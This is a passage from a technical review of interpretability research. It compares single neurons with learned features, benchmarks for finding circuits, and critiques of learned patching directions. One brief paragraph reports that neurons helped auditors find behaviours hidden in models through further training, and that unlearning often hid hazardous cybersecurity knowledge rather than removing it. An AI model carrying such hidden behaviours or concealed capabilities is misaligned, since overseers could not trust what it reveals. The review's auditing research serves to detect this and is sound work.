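The disagreement over the line break therefore probably comes from the models, not the methods. Size alone does not explain it, since steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B, while both methods fail there in a Llama model nearly eight times as large. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but patching there had no effect, so the presence of information about the rhyme is not enough for patching to work. The case for planning in Haiku depends on the interventions, and patching the whole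 state at its line break would allow a direct comparison with the open models.

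## Single neurons compared with learned features

Tracing a circuit through learned features requires a second network, which never reproduces the model exactly. The model's own MLP neurons can be studied without one, but researchers largely abandoned them because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds to French and another that responds to six unrelated word sequences.

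Superposition was the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents two concepts with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere, but each neuron's value depends on both concepts.

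Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons when they tried to train models without superposition. A model with one neuron, which is either on or off, might have to represent four equally common concepts that never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron is on only for concept A, the model gets A right and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that forcing activations to be sparse would not give them neurons that each respond to one concept, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

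In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still treat widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental difficulty for interpreting neurons. Other research from the same year suggests that the field gave up on neurons too early.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, neurons did far worse than features, but the "neurons" there were coordinates of a component's output. In an MLP layer, W₂ mixes the hidden units to produce this output, so its coordinates don't have the special status that the hidden units have. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with hidden units in Llama 3.1 8B.

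They used the same subject-verb agreement task, with 300 sentence pairs of each type to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness, which is how much of the preference for the right verb form remains when only the circuit's activations are set to their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

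A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It takes a single gradient, but first replaces each nonlinear operation with multiplication by a number that stays fixed for the given input. In Llama's MLP layers, each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, a gate value g and a second value u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g · s(g) and s(g) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

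For g = 2, s(g) is 0.88 and SiLU(g) is 1.76. The ordinary gradient of SiLU there is 1.09, so it would credit the input with 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, more than the whole output. RelP freezes s(g) at 0.88, so the credit is exactly 1.76. RelP also splits credit for the product with u equally between the two factors, and it freezes the attention weights and normalising divisors, as attribution graphs do. A neuron's score is the resulting gradient of the logit difference multiplied by the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences.

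With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the original model, and were about as sparse as circuits from autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. The neuron circuits also have no error terms in the MLP layers, whereas the feature circuits could include them. Results were similar when Arora and colleagues found the circuits from single sentences instead of matched pairs.

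A small circuit is only useful if someone can interpret its neurons. To test this, Arora and colleagues used the capitals task from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For Dallas, they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups of features in Haiku. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except the one representing the general idea of a state.

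The researchers already knew Haiku's categories when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, which makes the match with Haiku less striking. Some labels also fit loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group that promotes "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". The steering results are better evidence because they don't depend on the labels. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the group that promotes capitals could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

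Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They recommend comparing any new dictionary method with hidden units, a comparison that recent circuit studies had left out.

### What counts as one job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

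A neuron's two poles are its positive and negative activations. The MLP layer adds a · w to the residual stream, where a is the activation and w is the neuron's fixed vector. If g is 2, then u = 3 gives an activation of 5.3 and u = −3 gives −5.3, so the neuron can add w in one text and subtract it in another. Adding w may promote very different words from subtracting it. Counting the poles separately makes the comparison with features fair, because feature strengths in a standard sparse autoencoder are never negative. But a neuron with a different function at each pole then counts as two monosemantic units, although the neuron as a whole is polysemantic.

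The estimate also depends on what counts as a single function. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but the new standard also allows more variety in what a neuron responds to. During training, a neuron can start responding to new patterns that build on earlier ones, which the essay calls recursive generalization. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but anyone using the neuron to detect "diy" still has to rule out every other word that contains "iy".

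A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting more of its weak activations increases the number of functions attributed to it. Cammarata acknowledges these problems, calls the essay a working hypothesis, and says the percentage should be treated only as a rough guide.

The essay also re-examines the original case for superposition, which came partly from Inception v1, an image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easily interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. This is a good reason to attribute the uninterpretable neurons in that layer to its design, but it does not rule out superposition in language models.

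### Strong and weak activations

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether it is reasonable to concentrate on strong activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

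This is causal evidence that the model depends little on weak activations on average, although the average could hide larger damage on a few difficult tokens. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the percentage excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons they kept from 7.8 to about 18 percent. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers it to 12 percent for the same loss.

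The same post measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. The share of neurons needed falls with size in all four families of dense models, which have no experts. In Gemma 3, it falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed still rises.

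| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

So explaining everything a larger model does on one token takes more neurons, but a smaller share of its total. This is consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement, because their circuits only had to account for the choice between two verb forms.

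### Describing a neuron well enough to replace it

Tigges and colleagues also examined how each neuron's role varies. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the resulting small circuits into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with a far larger causal effect than the others.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague label such as "cities" would separate passages about Seattle from most random text. Partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones on a similar test.

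A second test of the descriptions was stricter. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the judge had to predict the neuron's activation at each token well enough to undo that damage, in text where the neuron is strongly active. The predicted values undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. For example, if removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 could be undone, this would mean undoing about 5.8. A vague label is much less likely to pass this test, because the judge has to get the strength right at each token. But the score covers only the range where neurons are easiest to describe, since Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation is, the more precisely they can describe it.

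These results may also depend on which text is sampled. One of the neurons studied responds to Colorado and, in rare cases, to "tornado", which a small sample could easily miss. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the Goodfire studies by pointing out that researchers took up this kind of work partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Descriptions based on ordinary text are least reliable in those situations.

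In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects which tokens each expert processes. According to inneratom-ai, expert neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens they receive. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the same tokens, so much of their apparent selectivity must come from the sorting. The post does not report this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

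### Reading what a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic on 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap instead examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They read these additions with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates the output words that a vector in the middle of the model tends to promote.

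A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of a later vector changes when one coordinate of an earlier vector changes slightly. The J-lens for layer l takes three steps:

1. Run the model on many texts, and at many token positions compute the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at layer l.
2. Average these Jacobians into one matrix, J(l).
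3. For a vector v at layer l, compute U J(l) v, where U is the model's output matrix. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score.

Geva and colleagues multiplied vectors directly by the output matrix, which treats the layers in between as if they changed nothing. Suppose the output direction of "the" is (1, 0) and the output direction of "John" is (0, 1), and the later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9). A direct reading of (1, 0) gives "the" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. The J-lens applies the average change first, so it gives "the" 0.2 and "John" 0.9.

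In October 2026, Anthropic reported that very noisy gradients from some token positions corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. Even a clean average may not describe what the later layers do with a vector in a particular sentence.

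In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 of layer 28 promotes "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because this is a percentage of cases, it does not mean that 99 percent of neurons have a single meaning. It is also consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes a single concept to the output, but it would be a poor detector for texts about the Gospels.

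The lens also gives every result in words, and some of a model's work may not be expressible in words. In a general account of its lens research, Anthropic says that the representations the lens identifies are not involved in most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts.

A second finding is that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when Shone and Dunlap moved it to most other layers. But in crosscoders, the direction for a single feature changes considerably from layer to layer. These results can both be true because a crosscoder's direction for a concept includes whatever other layers have added by that point, while moving a neuron's output tests only how the rest of the model responds to one fixed vector.

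### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap also traced the recall of facts to neurons, a much finer unit than the windows of layers used in causal tracing. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and recall ran along several interpretable paths. They conclude that facts are distributed across many neurons but are still readable.

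This agrees well with the finding in Pythia that many partial answers add up to the right one. In the Space Needle example, it suggests looking for a set of neurons that each promote something relevant, perhaps Seattle, the state of Washington or American cities in general, rather than for one neuron that stores the fact. But a neuron that promotes Seattle in many contexts may contribute to this answer without containing anything specific to the Space Needle, so even a readable list of neurons may not show where the model connects the building to the city.

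### Detection and steering with neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings, without training on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had similarly disappointing results when it used sparse autoencoders for detection.

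Neurons did better at steering than at detection, and adding their output vectors to the residual stream worked about as well as trained methods. This would be expected if a neuron's output vector matches a concept more cleanly than its activations do, since steering uses only the output vector w, while detection depends on when the neuron is active.

Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

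### Neurons and the residual stream

All these neurons are in MLP layers, whereas many sparse autoencoders, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, decompose the residual stream. A list of active neurons therefore leaves out the token's original vector and everything attention has added to it.

Bricken and colleagues found features easier to interpret than neurons at the same site, but they studied a one-layer model. The favourable results for neurons come from far larger models with gated MLP layers. Templeton and colleagues studied a large model but compared residual-stream features with MLP neurons, so the advantage they found for features may come partly from the difference in site. They also judged features and neurons by the texts that activate them, the test on which neurons do worst.

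Comparing the numbers of active units can be misleading for the same reason. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 expert neurons per layer on each token, and the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features per token. But the neurons describe only what one layer adds, while the features describe the sum of everything added up to the middle of the model.

Suppose one neuron in each of five layers adds a little to a direction that represents Seattle. A residual-stream feature could activate strongly on the total, while a list of the strongest neurons might leave out all five. If the list does include them, it shows which layers added the information, unlike the feature's activation.

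## Comparisons of the methods on the same tasks

Studies of neurons and features use different models, tasks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare, and the same is true of the other methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore built a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has four main tasks:

- completing a sentence with the indirect object, as in the circuit study of GPT-2
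- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt states the colour
- answering multiple-choice science questions at school level from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a hard part

The comparison uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt has fixed partner prompts for patching, so all methods work with the same contrasts. Researchers submit the circuit behind a task in one track and the part of an activation that holds a given concept in the other.

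### Scoring circuits of every size

Most circuit methods score the importance of each edge (a connection between components) and keep the highest-scoring edges. To test a circuit C, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with values from the partner prompt and computes its faithfulness f(C). This is the ratio that Marks and colleagues used, and it equals 1 when the circuit matches the full model.

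A method could do well at one circuit size by luck. The benchmark therefore measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges, and combines the results into two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here k is the share of edges in the circuit, from 0 to 1. A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, and the best circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. If their faithfulness is 0.5 at every size, both scores are 0.5. A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, as two heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit do. Faithfulness above 1 improves CPR but worsens CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

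The table gives the circuit-model distance for some of the methods.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Llama-3.1, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, colours | Llama-3.1, hard ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
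| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The integrated gradients method averages attribution patching's estimate over several points between the two prompts (five here). The learned mask method assigns a number to every edge and trains these numbers to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. The information flow routes method makes no intervention and includes an edge if one component's output vector closely resembles the next component's input vector.

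On the indirect object task in Llama-3.1, both gradient methods come within 0.01 of the full model, while information flow routes do worse than random circuits. This result is unusually bad for information flow routes, which beat random circuits in 8 of the 11 combinations of model and task and score 0.22 on arithmetic. Similarity between vectors evidently gives some information about a circuit, but much less than even an approximate intervention does.

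### Why exact patching is not always best

Exact edge patching does far worse than attribution patching on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures what attribution patching only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge, so they used fewer examples. It also measures the effect of removing one edge at a time, whereas testing a small circuit removes nearly all edges at once. If either of two edges is enough on its own, as in the OR case of activation patching, both score 0, and a small circuit may leave out both and fail.

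Such interactions cannot easily explain why exact patching does worse than its approximation, attribution patching, which also scores edges one at a time. The smaller number of examples seems a more likely cause. Interactions do matter in general, though. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark to test a method that accounts for interactions. The method's ranking of components beat a ranking by exact single-component effects on one summary measure of faithfulness across circuit sizes.

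In the same paper, the ranking of two methods depends on the score used. A rival method had a higher CPR than the interaction-aware method, mostly because the rival's circuits overshot the full model. The score 1 − CMD penalises overshooting, and its sum over the twelve combinations was 9.1 for the interaction-aware method and 1.0 for the rival.

All these scores measure how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, because nobody knows the true circuits of the four language models. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained another model to do the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. One version of attribution with integrated gradients scored 0.81. The version in the table scored 0.71, the same as information flow routes. Scoring edges at random gave 0.44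 and exact patching only 0.28, so exact patching tended to rank the true edges below the others. This result comes from one model built for the purpose, and ordinary training may produce different circuits, but it is a reason not to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits also finds the right edges.

### Improvements since the first results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered new circuit methods.

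One team averaged the edge scores of several methods. Its largest ensemble lowered the CMD for colour questions in Qwen-2.5 to 0.04, from a previous best of 0.05. On indirect objects in GPT-2, it reached a CPR of 2.43, so on average its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 itself. Its CMD on that task was 0.03, which is possible only if the two scores come from different selections of edges.

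A second team resampled the training data and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. Its distances were 0.01 to 0.04 on indirect objects in all four models, but 0.45 on colour questions in Llama-3.1, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its results were also uneven, with distances of 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

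RelP, the gradient method that produced such small neuron circuits, also does well here. Arora and colleagues tested it on five tasks in Llama-3.1, and it had the smallest distance on three and the second-smallest on the other two.

### Exchanging a single variable

The benchmark's other track begins with a short algorithm that the language model might follow. For addition, this is the method taught at school, with a "carry" variable that is 1 when the last digits add up to at least 10. An interchange intervention then makes the same change in the algorithm and in the model:

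1. The base prompt is "17+25=". Since 7 + 5 is 12, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. The partner prompt is "30+47=", where the carry is 0.
3. In the algorithm, set the carry on the base prompt to 0. The tens digits now give 1 + 2 = 3 and the last digit is still 2, so the answer becomes 32.
4. In the language model, run the base prompt, but replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry with its value from the partner's run. If the model also answers 32, that is evidence for the proposed location.

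The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the two answers agree. This test is more specific than checking whether a patch changes the answer, because an arbitrary disturbance would rarely turn 42 into 32.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activation to replace. If h_b is the activation on the base prompt and h_s the one on the partner, the patched activation is

h(new) = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

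The columns of P are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a subspace. The language model stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts P so that the model's answers after the exchange match the algorithm's. If P has a single column, the exchange is the patch along one direction that Makelov and colleagues studied.

Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with three other methods, which divide an activation into its ordinary coordinates, its principal components (perpendicular directions of greatest variance), or sparse autoencoder features. For each of these three, they train a mask to select which parts to exchange. All four methods therefore use the algorithm as supervision, but only DAS also uses it to construct the directions. A fifth method exchanges the whole activation.

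For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, while the partner prompt labels them Q to T and the second is right. Copying only the position from the partner prompt into the base prompt should make the model answer B. Copying the answer letter should produce R, and so should copying the whole final state, because it contains everything the model needs for its answer. The whole vector therefore scores 100 percent for the letter in its best layer, but this score is little evidence of where the model encodes the letter separately from the position.

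The table gives the average accuracy across layers, in percent. The country column comes from another dataset, RAVEL. An exchange succeeds there if it changes the country that the model associates with a city but not the continent or language.

| Method | Answer position, easy ARC, Gemma-2 | Answer position, easy ARC, Llama-3.1 | Country, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
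| DAS | 76 | 74 | 57 | 31 | 54 |
| Masked coordinates | 63 | 69 | 53 | 33 | 47 |
| Masked principal components | 64 | 72 | 47 | 32 | 37 |
| Masked SAE features | 54 | 55 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 43 | 47 | 49 | 29 | 35 |

DAS performs best in every case except the carry in Gemma-2, where all five methods score close to chance. Those scores don't show that the methods are equally good, because Gemma-2 may not use a carry at all, or may encode it in a form that none of them can isolate. Gemma-2 also splits numbers into digits, whereas Llama-3.1, which shows faint signs of a carry, does not.

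The benchmark's best-known conclusion is that SAE features are no better than neurons, by which Mueller and colleagues mean single dimensions of any hidden vector, here mostly coordinates of the residual stream. Dividing the activation into SAE features did not make these particular variables easier to isolate. The conclusion does not apply to the hidden units of MLP layers, which gave much smaller circuits than output coordinates in Arora and colleagues' study. It also does not mean that individual coordinates stand for concepts, since a mask can choose many of them at once.

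In the competition, another team added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. The simpler version of their method raised average accuracy in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70 percent for countries and from 75 to 84 percent for continents, but accuracy for the carry stayed about the same. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including ones that are not in the model. Powerful probes have a similar problem because they can memorise their examples, but here the learned part can also change the model's output.

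### Effects that come from training the subspace

Patching even a linear subspace can activate a dormant pathway and produce an effect that the model would not normally produce, as rank-one edits of facts can. Makelov and colleagues use a toy network to show that such a patch can look exactly like a genuine one. The network returns its input x unchanged. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is the third value plus twice the second, so the output normally comes entirely from the third unit.

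With a base input of 1 and a partner input of 3, patching the third unit gives an output of 3. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output is again 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, although the third unit hasn't changed.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 using indirect-object prompts that differ only in the order of the two names. They trained DAS to find a direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP that carries the name order at the final token. The circuit study had found no significant contribution from that layer. They measured how much a patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 percent means the preference disappears.

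Patching the learned direction reduced the model's score on the task by 46.7 percent, while patching the entire MLP activation raised it by 8 percent. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores cut the direction's effect to 13.5 percent. If the direction had carried the names' order to the rest of the model, removing an ignored part should have barely changed the effect.

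A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 looks much more credible. Patching it had an effect of 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for patching the whole residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction without DAS, by calculating which change would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other, and patching it had an effect of 111.5 percent. These effects fit the known circuit, because the signal has to pass through this site to reach the name movers.

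Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy network gives the first point some support, because rotating the network's coordinates makes the supposedly illusory direction take over the role of the genuine one. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

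Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a reference that avoids most of this argument. Patching the whole state at a site involves no training, so its effect is what the network itself passes on from there. If a learned direction has a larger effect, the excess needs another explanation. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output measure. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

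e(d) = (d · w)(d · Δ)

and the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back.

Suppose two activations differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output is the dot product of the activation with w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching only along Δ. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.21. A method that selects the direction with the largest effect will choose the halfway direction, although it isolates the difference between the activations less cleanly. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion described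 by Makelov and colleagues.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching on 90 tasks and 14 models. Patching the whole of the last state before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input (the total effect). DAS trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a higher probability of the partner's answer, had an effect significantly larger than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the total effect, from the same starting directions, its effect differed from the total by a median of 3.0 percent. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective.

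They also examined 18,221 sites inside six small models, and DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, for example, patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 9 percent of the total effect, while patching the DAS direction moved it by 86 percent. DAS usually had little effect at sites the network hardly uses. At the 4,300 sites where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence, the median effect of DAS was only 4 percent of the total.

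These findings partly support both sides. Learned directions often do more than the network does at the same site, as Makelov and colleagues claimed, but much of the problem lies in how researchers train them, as Wu and colleagues argued. The findings do not mean that DAS's lead in the benchmark is an artefact. The whole vector carries both the position of an answer and its letter, so a subspace has to do better than the whole vector to exchange the position alone. But the benchmark rewards the same matches that DAS trains for, so Mueller and colleagues treat DAS's score as an upper reference for unsupervised methods.

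### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods on many more concepts, 500 of them taken from the public descriptions of Gemma Scope features, and generates texts with and without each concept. For detection, each concept has 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. For steering, the model responds to ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Half of the instructions are used to choose the best strength and the other half to score the method.

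In *AxBench*, simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, as Templeton and colleagues had thought possible with more examples per concept. The choice of concepts helps the autoencoders by ensuring that each concept has a feature with a matching description, but it also means that a feature with a wrong description will fail even if it represents something else very well. *AxBench* therefore tests features together with their labels.

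*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. It uses the ratings from *AxBench* on two layers of Gemma-2-9B, with material from several Stack Exchange forums. The two results are compatible, because a method that does worse on one set of concepts may do better on another, but it would be unwise to cite either as a general verdict on steering with features.

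### What preset concepts leave out

All these tests start from a concept that someone has already named, so they cannot measure how well a method reveals concepts that nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind still sees finding such concepts as the main use for sparse autoencoders. DAS needs a hypothesis before it can start. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary might score lower than DAS at locating where a model represents the position of an answer, and still lead a researcher to a variable that is missing from the proposed algorithm.

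A high score also does not explain anything that the algorithm takes as given. The multiple-choice algorithm, for example, gets the position of the right answer from a lookup table, so even a perfect match would not explain how the model works out which answer is right. The concept track also excludes prompts that the model gets wrong, so it cannot test explanations of the model's errors.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that existing circuit benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether explanations of what those components do are correct. The paper uses models with known circuits to build a first benchmark for such explanations.

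### Checking attention patterns by patching

The benchmark's baselines don't include attention weights on their own, but two recent studies compare attention patterns with the results of patching.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 tiny transformers with two layers of one head each. The models learned to predict the next token in sequences made of groups of three tokens in random order, one standing for a cause and two for its effects. In each model, one layer had sparse attention, concentrated on a few positions, and the other spread its attention more evenly. Mohammadpour and Franke replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output from another run and measured how much of the difference between the two runs' outputs this recovered.

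Patching the layer with sparse attention recovered a large share of the difference in both groups of models, while patching the other layer recovered almost nothing. The sparse layer was the first in 31 models and the second in 14, so depth alone would not have identified it. Patching both attention layers recovered no more than patching the sparse one. Patching the skip connection, which carries the token's own vector past the attention layer, recovered 0.469 of the difference, and patching it together with the sparse attention recovered all of it.

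Here the attention pattern correctly identifies the layer that matters. But the attention weights depend only on the tokens' positions, not on what the tokens stand for. The information about causes and effects comes from the token vectors, which the head roughly averages. The agreement may also fail in large language models, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token would count as sparse, and many such heads contribute very little.

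Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model to make its attention easier to interpret. An ordinary softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. They added a gate Aᵢⱼ to each attention weight αᵢⱼ, so that a head's output becomes

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼαᵢⱼvⱼ

The gate is open (1) with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, and otherwise closed (0). Further training reduced the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to a target. In GPT-2, the original loss was 3.48 and the target was 3.50, and 0.22 percent of the gates stayed open. In OLMo-7B, a much larger model, 0.44 percent stayed open.

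They then gave GPT-2 a string of letters followed by the same string without its last letter, and had it predict the missing letter. They patched each head to rank its importance, then counted how many of the top heads were needed to account for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right letter. It took 61 of the 144 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. These nine heads mostly attended to a single earlier position at a fixed distance, as expected of heads that copy. On other tasks in the two models, the sparse versions used 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between positions.

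A closed gate blocks any direct contribution through that connection, whereas a connection with a small softmax weight can still contribute. An open gate doesn't show that the contribution matters, and Draye and colleagues still needed patching to select the nine heads. The training also changed the weights of the whole model, so the nine heads belong to a modified GPT-2 and can't be used to identify which of the original model's 61 heads did most of the copying.
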